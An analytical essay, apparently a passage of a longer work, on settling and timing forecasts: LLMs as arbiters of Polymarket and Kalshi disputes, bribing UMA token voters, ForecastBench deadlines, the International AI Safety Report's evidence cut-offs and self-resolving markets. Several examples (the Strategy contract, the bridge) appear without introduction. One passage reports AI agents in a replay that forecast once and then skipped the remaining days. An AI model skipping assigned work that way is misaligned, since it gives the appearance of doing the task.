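A language model has no tokens to lose and usually no shares in the contract, so it might settle disputes more neutrally than token holders do. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 Polymarket questions that had been disputed at least once and had a final answer. Each model could search the web, answered each question three times, and was scored on its majority answer.

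DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final outcome most often, on 89.6% of the questions. Qwen Max reached 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 88.0%, while two versions of GPT-4o reached 78.4% and 71.4%. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 96% of the questions.

These figures measure agreement with the final outcome, which is not necessarily correct. On the Strategy contract, a model that applied the original wording and answered "Yes" would have been marked wrong. Some outcomes were also reached without a vote. A typical record in the data reads "proposed", "disputed", "proposed", "resolved", which means that nobody challenged the second proposal and the token holders never voted. Many of those questions were probably easy to answer by the time of the second proposal.

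Wen and colleagues told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision. The models could therefore use evidence that appeared after a contract's deadline but before the ruling, such as Strategy's filing. They still had to determine from the rules whether that evidence counted. The limit was only an instruction, so a model that came across later reports could have learned the outcome.

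The researchers then tested whether models could predict disputes from a contract's rules. On a balanced set of 1,098 disputed and undisputed questions, where guessing would be right half the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o 40%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mostly from later events, such as conflicting reports or delayed confirmation, rather than from unclear wording. Another possible explanation is that the models are bad at noticing gaps in rules. The Strategy contract fits both explanations, because its wording looked clear until a disclosure arrived after the midnight deadline.

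*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) studied when models should leave a decision to people. Three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) answered 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. All three read the same articles, up to ten per question.

| Procedure | Agreement with Kalshi's outcome |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% |
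| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Debate | About 76% |
| Unanimous, high-confidence answers only (47% of questions) | 97.9% |

The vote beat the best single model by only about 12 questions, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Debate did worse than any model alone. Kota attributes this to models abandoning correct answers when others argued confidently for wrong ones.

Kota therefore proposes that the models settle a question only when all three agree with high confidence, and that people decide the rest. This rule separates easy questions from hard ones fairly well, since the weighted vote would be right on only about 71% of the questions sent to people. But roughly 12 of the 559 automatic answers would still be wrong, and people couldn't find them by looking for disagreement between the models.

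The models did much better on sports and finance, with over 92% agreement, than on cryptocurrencies and companies, where every procedure stayed below 67%. The Strategy contract belongs to both weak categories. Its main difficulty might not have made the models disagree with each other. Three models could well all answer "Yes" when given the original rule, and could all answer "No" when given the clarification.

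Kota handled late evidence with a filter that admitted articles published up to one day after a market's resolution date. If that day is counted from the 31 May deadline, the filter would have just admitted Strategy's filing, but the models would not have seen a filing made on 2 June. Such a setting can decide a contract, as Polymarket's clarification did, so an operator that uses AI arbiters should take the cut-off from the contract and publish it before trading starts.

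### Making a wrong vote unprofitable

Plans to improve or replace UMA's vote were on hold in mid-2026, according to Bloomberg reporting that Cross cites. Polymarket was still using the process in December. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* (2026) reports that a contract about the wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's unidentified inventor, went to final review that month after traders challenged two "Yes" proposals.

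The voters' own bets are a separate worry. Galaxy cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that at least one voter had a financial stake in the contract in about one in five disputes. For this reason, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat wrong settlements as a security problem in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*. Their leading example is a 2025 contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. There was no qualifying agreement, but somebody proposed "Yes" too early, and UMA's process ended with "Yes" even though others challenged the proposal.

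Suppose the bridge stays shut, and on 1 July an attacker buys 500,000 "yes" shares at 2 cents each, for $10,000. If he can get voters to declare the bridge open, he receives $500,000. UMA's penalty would not stop him, because it falls on voters in the minority and he would control the majority. UMA relies instead on the expectation that a corrupt vote would lower its token's value during the week he needs to withdraw his deposit. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to the profit from any particular contract and does not compensate the traders he cheated.

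Under one proposal, voters would commit a deposit to each disputed contract. The deposits needed to control the vote must be worth at least as much as an attacker could gain. If an attacker could make $490,000 and 65% of the deposits decide the vote, voters would have to commit about $754,000 in total, because 65% of that is $490,000. Anyone who thinks a vote was wrong could then post a bond and appeal to trusted reviewers. If the reviewers agree, they would take the deposits behind the wrong answer and use them to compensate the traders.

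Most disputes would never reach the reviewers. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of past challenges concerned proposals made before the specified time, a mistake that an ordinary vote can correct. Voters also need to be paid for checking the evidence. In simulations with data from Polymarket and UMA, the necessary reward was at most about $120 for 99% of the contracts that attracted enough deposits, assuming a moderate cost of checking. It stayed below $500 even when checking was expensive. Contracts as large as the one on Iran would presumably have the most trouble attracting enough deposits.

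An appeal helps only if the reviewers can tell which answer is correct. In the Strategy dispute, reviewers bound by the clarification would have upheld "No", while reviewers bound by the original rule would probably have overturned it. Galaxy proposes remedies that address this problem more directly. Polymarket would label each contract as depending on either the event or its confirmation, set the standard of evidence when it lists the contract, and not change it after people have bet. Voters with shares in a contract would have to abstain. Where a filing or a price feed can show the answer, a fixed procedure would settle the contract without a vote.

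## Freezing a judgment: a benchmark, an expert report and a market with a random end

Polymarket announced its cut-off for evidence after the evidence had arrived, when traders could already see who would benefit. An operator can avoid this by deciding in advance how the closing time will be set. The benchmark ForecastBench sets the same due date for everyone. The International AI Safety Report stops admitting evidence some weeks before publication and issues updates later. In a self-resolving market, trading ends at a random time, and the last forecast is treated as the answer.

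### Why forecasters need a common date

Suppose two equally skilled forecasters both give the bridge a 0.5 chance of opening on time. An inspection on 5 May will move a rational forecast to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. A forecaster who must answer on 1 May has an expected Brier score of 0.25, while one who can wait until 6 May has an expected score of 0.16. By Augenblick and Rabin's identity, this advantage of 0.09 equals the expected squared movement of a rational forecast between the two dates. So if people could choose when to give their only forecast, they would do best to wait.

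*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collects all forecasts for a round by one deadline. Rounds now repeat every two weeks, according to *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds).

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 10 days before the due date | Software picks 500 questions |
| Due date, 00:00 UTC | AI teams receive the questions |
| Due date, 23:59:59 UTC | Submissions close |
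| 14 days later | Scoring begins |
| 50 days later | New systems enter the main leaderboard |

Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from public statistics. Each market question comes with the price or crowd forecast from the day the software picked it, so that figure is ten days old by the forecasting deadline. The questions and these figures are frozen early, but forecasters may use any news that appears before the deadline.

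Karger and colleagues chose the ten days to leave time for a survey of human forecasters. They gave AI teams only one day, to make the test harder to game. Even with a common deadline, a person who answered early in the ten days and never returned would have had less news to draw on than an AI system that answered on the last day. After the deadline nobody can revise a forecast, so a team that changes its mind has to wait for the next round of questions.

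### What ten days of news are worth

In the pseudonymous analysis *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) measured how much less accurate the old prices were on 3,175 market questions that have since resolved. The frozen price had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price on the due date had 0.0767. If prices were rational, that 0.0076 difference would mean they typically moved by about nine percentage points in ten days. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best AI systems' scores on market questions were improving by 0.015 a year. By that estimate, ten days of news improved the score by about as much as half a year of AI progress.

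Models forecast much more accurately with an old market price than with no price. ForecastBench runs its own models with and without the frozen price, and reports accuracy on the Brier Index, the 0 to 100 scale that Murphy also used. According to Dominus, the models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. Some models come close to doing that. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its prompts.

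To adjust for question difficulty, the main leaderboard subtracts the squared error of the due-date price from each forecaster's squared error on a market question. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market and none demonstrably better. The analysis describes them as losing to the price shown in the prompt, but the calculation uses the newer due-date price. Someone who copied the prompt price would also have lost to the due-date price, by 0.0076 on average, so part of the shortfall may come from old information rather than bad judgment. The organisers use the due-date price because teams with web access could have looked it up. Still, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than someone who copied the prompt price.

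### Scoring questions that are still open

Some market questions stay open for years, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Under the original rules, Karger and colleagues score forecasts on these questions every night against the previous day's crowd forecast, and replace that score once the answer is known.

Suppose a forecaster said 0.7 for the bridge and the crowd now says 0.6. Her provisional score is (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. If the crowd's probability is right, her expected final score is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.25. The provisional score omits the second term, which is the uncertainty that remains. The omission doesn't affect comparisons between forecasters who answered the same questions, because it is the same for all of them. But it would make someone with many open questions look too good next to someone whose questions have closed. The provisional score also penalises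 a forecaster who knows more than the crowd until the outcome proves her right.

The answer to a question based on statistics can change after the event if the source revises its figures. ForecastBench then rescores the old forecasts against the revised figures.

### A human forecast frozen since 2024

The human forecasts in the comparison are much older than ten days. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, and ForecastBench still measures new AI systems against those answers. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with them. The institute acknowledged that the comparison depends on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not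 So Fast* objects that AI systems that keep improving are being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but the objection is reasonable.

The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions two years apart, so a common date cannot make their scores comparable. The institute instead compares each side with the market. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' median forecast beat the due-date price by 0.0173 (0.0830 against 0.1003, where lower is better). To match them, an AI system in 2026 has to beat the market by a similar margin on its own questions. This comparison is fair only if markets are as easy to beat now as they were in 2024. If prices have become more accurate since then, perhaps because AI systems now trade in these markets, the newer systems face a harder test.

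The superforecasters' published score has also changed, although their forecasts are fixed. Dominus reports that it fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, while their lead over the market stayed the same. The score fell without the superforecasters getting worse, because it combines that lead with the average difficulty of all market questions in the pool, which had risen by 37%.

### An hour and a half to answer

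Metaculus uses even shorter windows in its tournaments for AI forecasters, or bots. In 2024, it kept each question open for 24 hours, hid the human community's forecast and counted only the forecast in force at the close. By spring 2026, the window was an hour and a half, and a new question opened every two hours, day and night. Ten professional forecasters had three days for each question they shared with the bots, ending when the bots' window closed. The bots could not see their forecasts.

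Metaculus reports that the professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question in spring. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts their summer lead at 0.26. Neither lead is statistically significant. For a yes/no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. The inspection that moves a forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 is therefore worth about 19 points to a team that sees the result before answering. If only one team could see such a result on one question in fifteen, that would be worth as much as the professionals' spring lead. When the teams are this close, it is essential that both forecasting windows close at the same time.

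Such short windows measure how well a bot forecasts from the evidence available at one moment. They don't show whether it would notice a failed inspection three weeks later. In the FutureSim replay, some agents forecast on the first day and then skipped the remaining days. A bot that did the same could still do well in these tournaments.

### An expert report with updates

An expert report needs a much longer gap between its cut-off and its publication, because many people have to review the text and agree on it. World leaders called for the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The January 2025 edition covered evidence up to 5 December 2024.

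Later that December, OpenAI announced early test results for its o3 model, which scored much higher than any earlier model on difficult programming and reasoning tests. Bengio described the results in a separate chair's note and asked readers to bear in mind, when reading the risk assessments, that AI had gained capabilities since the experts finished writing.

A note like this separates what the experts reviewed together from what the chair added later, but readers must work out themselves how much each assessment should change. The chair also has to choose which late results to mention, and if he picks only striking ones, readers will hear about surprising advances sooner than about disappointments.

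By October 2025 the evidence in that edition was ten months old. In the foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the first of two shorter "Key Updates", Bengio argues that AI moves too quickly for one report a year, since significant changes can happen within months or even weeks. This update covers capabilities and their implications for risk. It reports that new training techniques had enabled AI systems to reason step by step and work on their own for longer, which created new challenges in biological risk, cyber security and the oversight of AI. The second update, in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

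The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. It narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. In the foreword, Bengio gives two reasons: rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and a narrower report complements other work, such as that of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

The writers reopen the report on a schedule and by topic, rather than when a statistical alarm such as CUSUM goes off. Updating by topic is quick, but it leaves the report with judgments of different ages. In November 2025, someone could have read about capabilities as of that autumn alongside an assessment of another subject from the previous December. If an update did not mention a subject, readers could not tell whether nothing had changed or the writers had left it for later. Subjects outside the narrower scope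 of the 2026 edition may keep the older date even longer. Printing a date next to each major judgment would show readers how old it is.

### A market without an outside answer

Some questions never get an answer that everyone can check. If the bridge opens late, nobody can observe whether a night shift would have finished it by June. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market for such questions in which a late forecast replaces the outcome.

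Participants arrive one at a time, see all earlier reports and state a probability once. After each report, the market ends with a small probability α. Suppose a participant changes the probability from q₀ to q, and the last report is r. Once the market has ended, she receives

r ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)),

multiplied by whatever stake the operator chooses. The last few participants, k of them, receive a flat fee instead.

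Take a stake of $100 and an opening probability of 0.5. An engineer reports 0.8, and the final report is 0.9. Leaving out the participants in between, she earns

$100 × [0.9 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.2/0.5)] = $33.

If the final report were 0.4, she would lose $36. She makes money whenever it is above about 0.66.

The engineer's best report is her expected value of r. If she tells the truth and later participants believe her, that value is her own probability, because rational forecasts are martingales. The payment rule would then reward her for reporting that probability.

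But she can also influence r by lying. Suppose she has weak evidence, which justifies 0.6, and the others know that an engineer may have either weak evidence or strong evidence, which justifies 0.9. An honest report earns her $2 on average, but she could claim 0.9 to try to raise the final report. The table shows her expected payment for this lie if each later participant has an independent signal that is right 80% of the time.

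| Later signals, including the last participant's | Expected final report after the lie | Expected payment for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | $37 |
| 1 | 0.85 | $26 |
| 2 | 0.79 | $12 |
| 3 | 0.74 | $2.40 |
| 4 | 0.71 | −$5 |

With four later signals, the final report depends enough on other people's evidence that she does better by telling the truth. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, in general, honest reporting is a participant's best strategy if everyone else is honest and the last participant has enough independent signals that the earlier one could not see. Participants too close to the end would still be tempted to lie, so they get the flat fee.

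Because the market ends at random, participants can't know in advance who will get that fee. If the operator wants about 20 scored reports and sets k = 4, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula gives α = 1/(20 + 4), or about 4%. Each participant then has an 84% chance that the final report will decide her payment. The market also has a 16% chance of ending within its first four reports, in which case everybody gets the flat fee.

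### What honesty depends on

The proof assumes that participants share a prior, reason perfectly and care only about their expected payment. Different evidence must lead to different probabilities, so that others can infer what a participant saw. The participants' signals must be independent given the true answer, and cannot be arbitrarily weak or arbitrarily strong. Four copies of one language model that had read the same documents would not meet the independence condition, so they might not correct the effect of an early lie as four participants with independent signals would.

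Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone expects the others to repeat the opening probability whatever they know, nobody can gain by reporting anything else. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this equilibrium less plausible because it yields zero payments.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. This isn't evidence that self-resolving markets work, because the traders had expected real results to decide their payments. The review likens a market that is openly settled on its own price to a bubble with no fundamental value. The random end and flat fee are meant to overcome part of this problem, but only an experiment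 in which participants know the payment rule could show whether they do. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call for empirical tests.

### When the evidence or the target changes before the last report

New evidence about a fixed question does not, by itself, make an honest report a bad choice. The engineer cannot predict which way the news will move the final report, so the final report's expected value is still her own probability. But her payment becomes riskier. If she reports 0.8 and a failed weld later brings the final report down to 0.2, she loses $64, even though her report was right given the evidence at the time. New evidence can also help by making the last participant better informed.

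Shared news causes two other problems. If later participants all read the same inspection report, their signals are no longer independent, and they may count the report twice, as panel members can. The proof takes the order of arrival as given, but if people can choose when to report, they may wait for public news. Suppose the market stands at 0.5 and tomorrow's inspection will move it to 0.8 or 0.2. Whoever enters the result first earns about $19 on average, without any private knowledge. The engineer with weak evidence earns only $2 by reporting today. If she can report only once and expects to be quick tomorrow, she should wait, as long as the market is unlikely to end overnight.

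So a random end does not always speed up reporting. It made Caldentey and Stacchetti's insider trade sooner because he received a steady flow of private news and had something to lose by waiting. The engineer loses little by waiting and has a large public announcement to wait for.

Reports are distorted far more when the correct answer changes over time. Suppose one person each day reports the probability that the crane is working that day. The crane switches between working and broken with probability 0.1 a day, as before. The engineer is 90% sure that it is working today. If her payment depends on the report made three days from now, which has an expected value of 0.70, she does better by reporting 0.70 than her honest 0.90.

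With α = 1/24 and k = 4, the report that decides her payment comes at least four days later, and usually much later. Averaged over the possible end dates, that report's expected value is about 0.53. The payment rule therefore rewards her for reporting 0.53, so the market captures almost none of what she knows about today's crane.

As with other moving targets, the operator can prevent this by putting a date in the question. If the question asks about noon on 1 May, a maintenance log that turns up on 10 May provides better evidence about the answer without changing it. Changing the question's wording causes the same problem as a moving crane. Suppose the operator decides halfway through that a crane on half power counts as working. The final report will use the new definition, and no outside answer will ever be used to compensate people who used the old one.

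### Old forecasts, unused evidence and waiting

| Design | Age of the judgment | Evidence left out | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Grows until the question resolves | Everything after the due date | At most until the end of the due date |
| International AI Safety Report | About 14 months from the first edition's cut-off to the 2026 edition | Late results that no note or update covers | Readers may put off decisions until the next edition |
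| Self-resolving market | Depends on when it happens to end | Everything after the last report | Strong if public news is due |

ForecastBench can ignore late evidence because its purpose is to compare forecasters. The official wants to know about the bridge, so she needs a way to reopen the question. For self-resolving markets, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest dividing participants into batches and paying each batch according to a different late report. The market could then continue indefinitely, and participants would get their money sooner. But changing the reference report removes the limit on how much the operator might have to pay.

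A simpler plan is to borrow ForecastBench's timetable and ask for new forecasts at regular intervals, with a common deadline for each round. Suppose that news about the bridge arrives as fast as it did for the market questions that Dominus measured, and that a forecast's Brier score worsens steadily as it ages. If she collected new forecasts every two weeks, the latest ones would be a week old on average, and their Brier score would be about 0.005 worse than if they were fresh. If she collected them every two months, it would be about 0.023 worse, slightly more than the gap of 0.020 that Bastani and colleagues found between superforecasters and the best language model in October 2025.

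These averages matter less to her than the age of the forecast on the day she has to act. If the ferry company needs an answer by 20 May, she should close a round on 19 May, even if the previous round closed only a few days earlier. Evidence that arrives on 21 May can still improve the forecast, but it will help her only if the contract lets her cancel.
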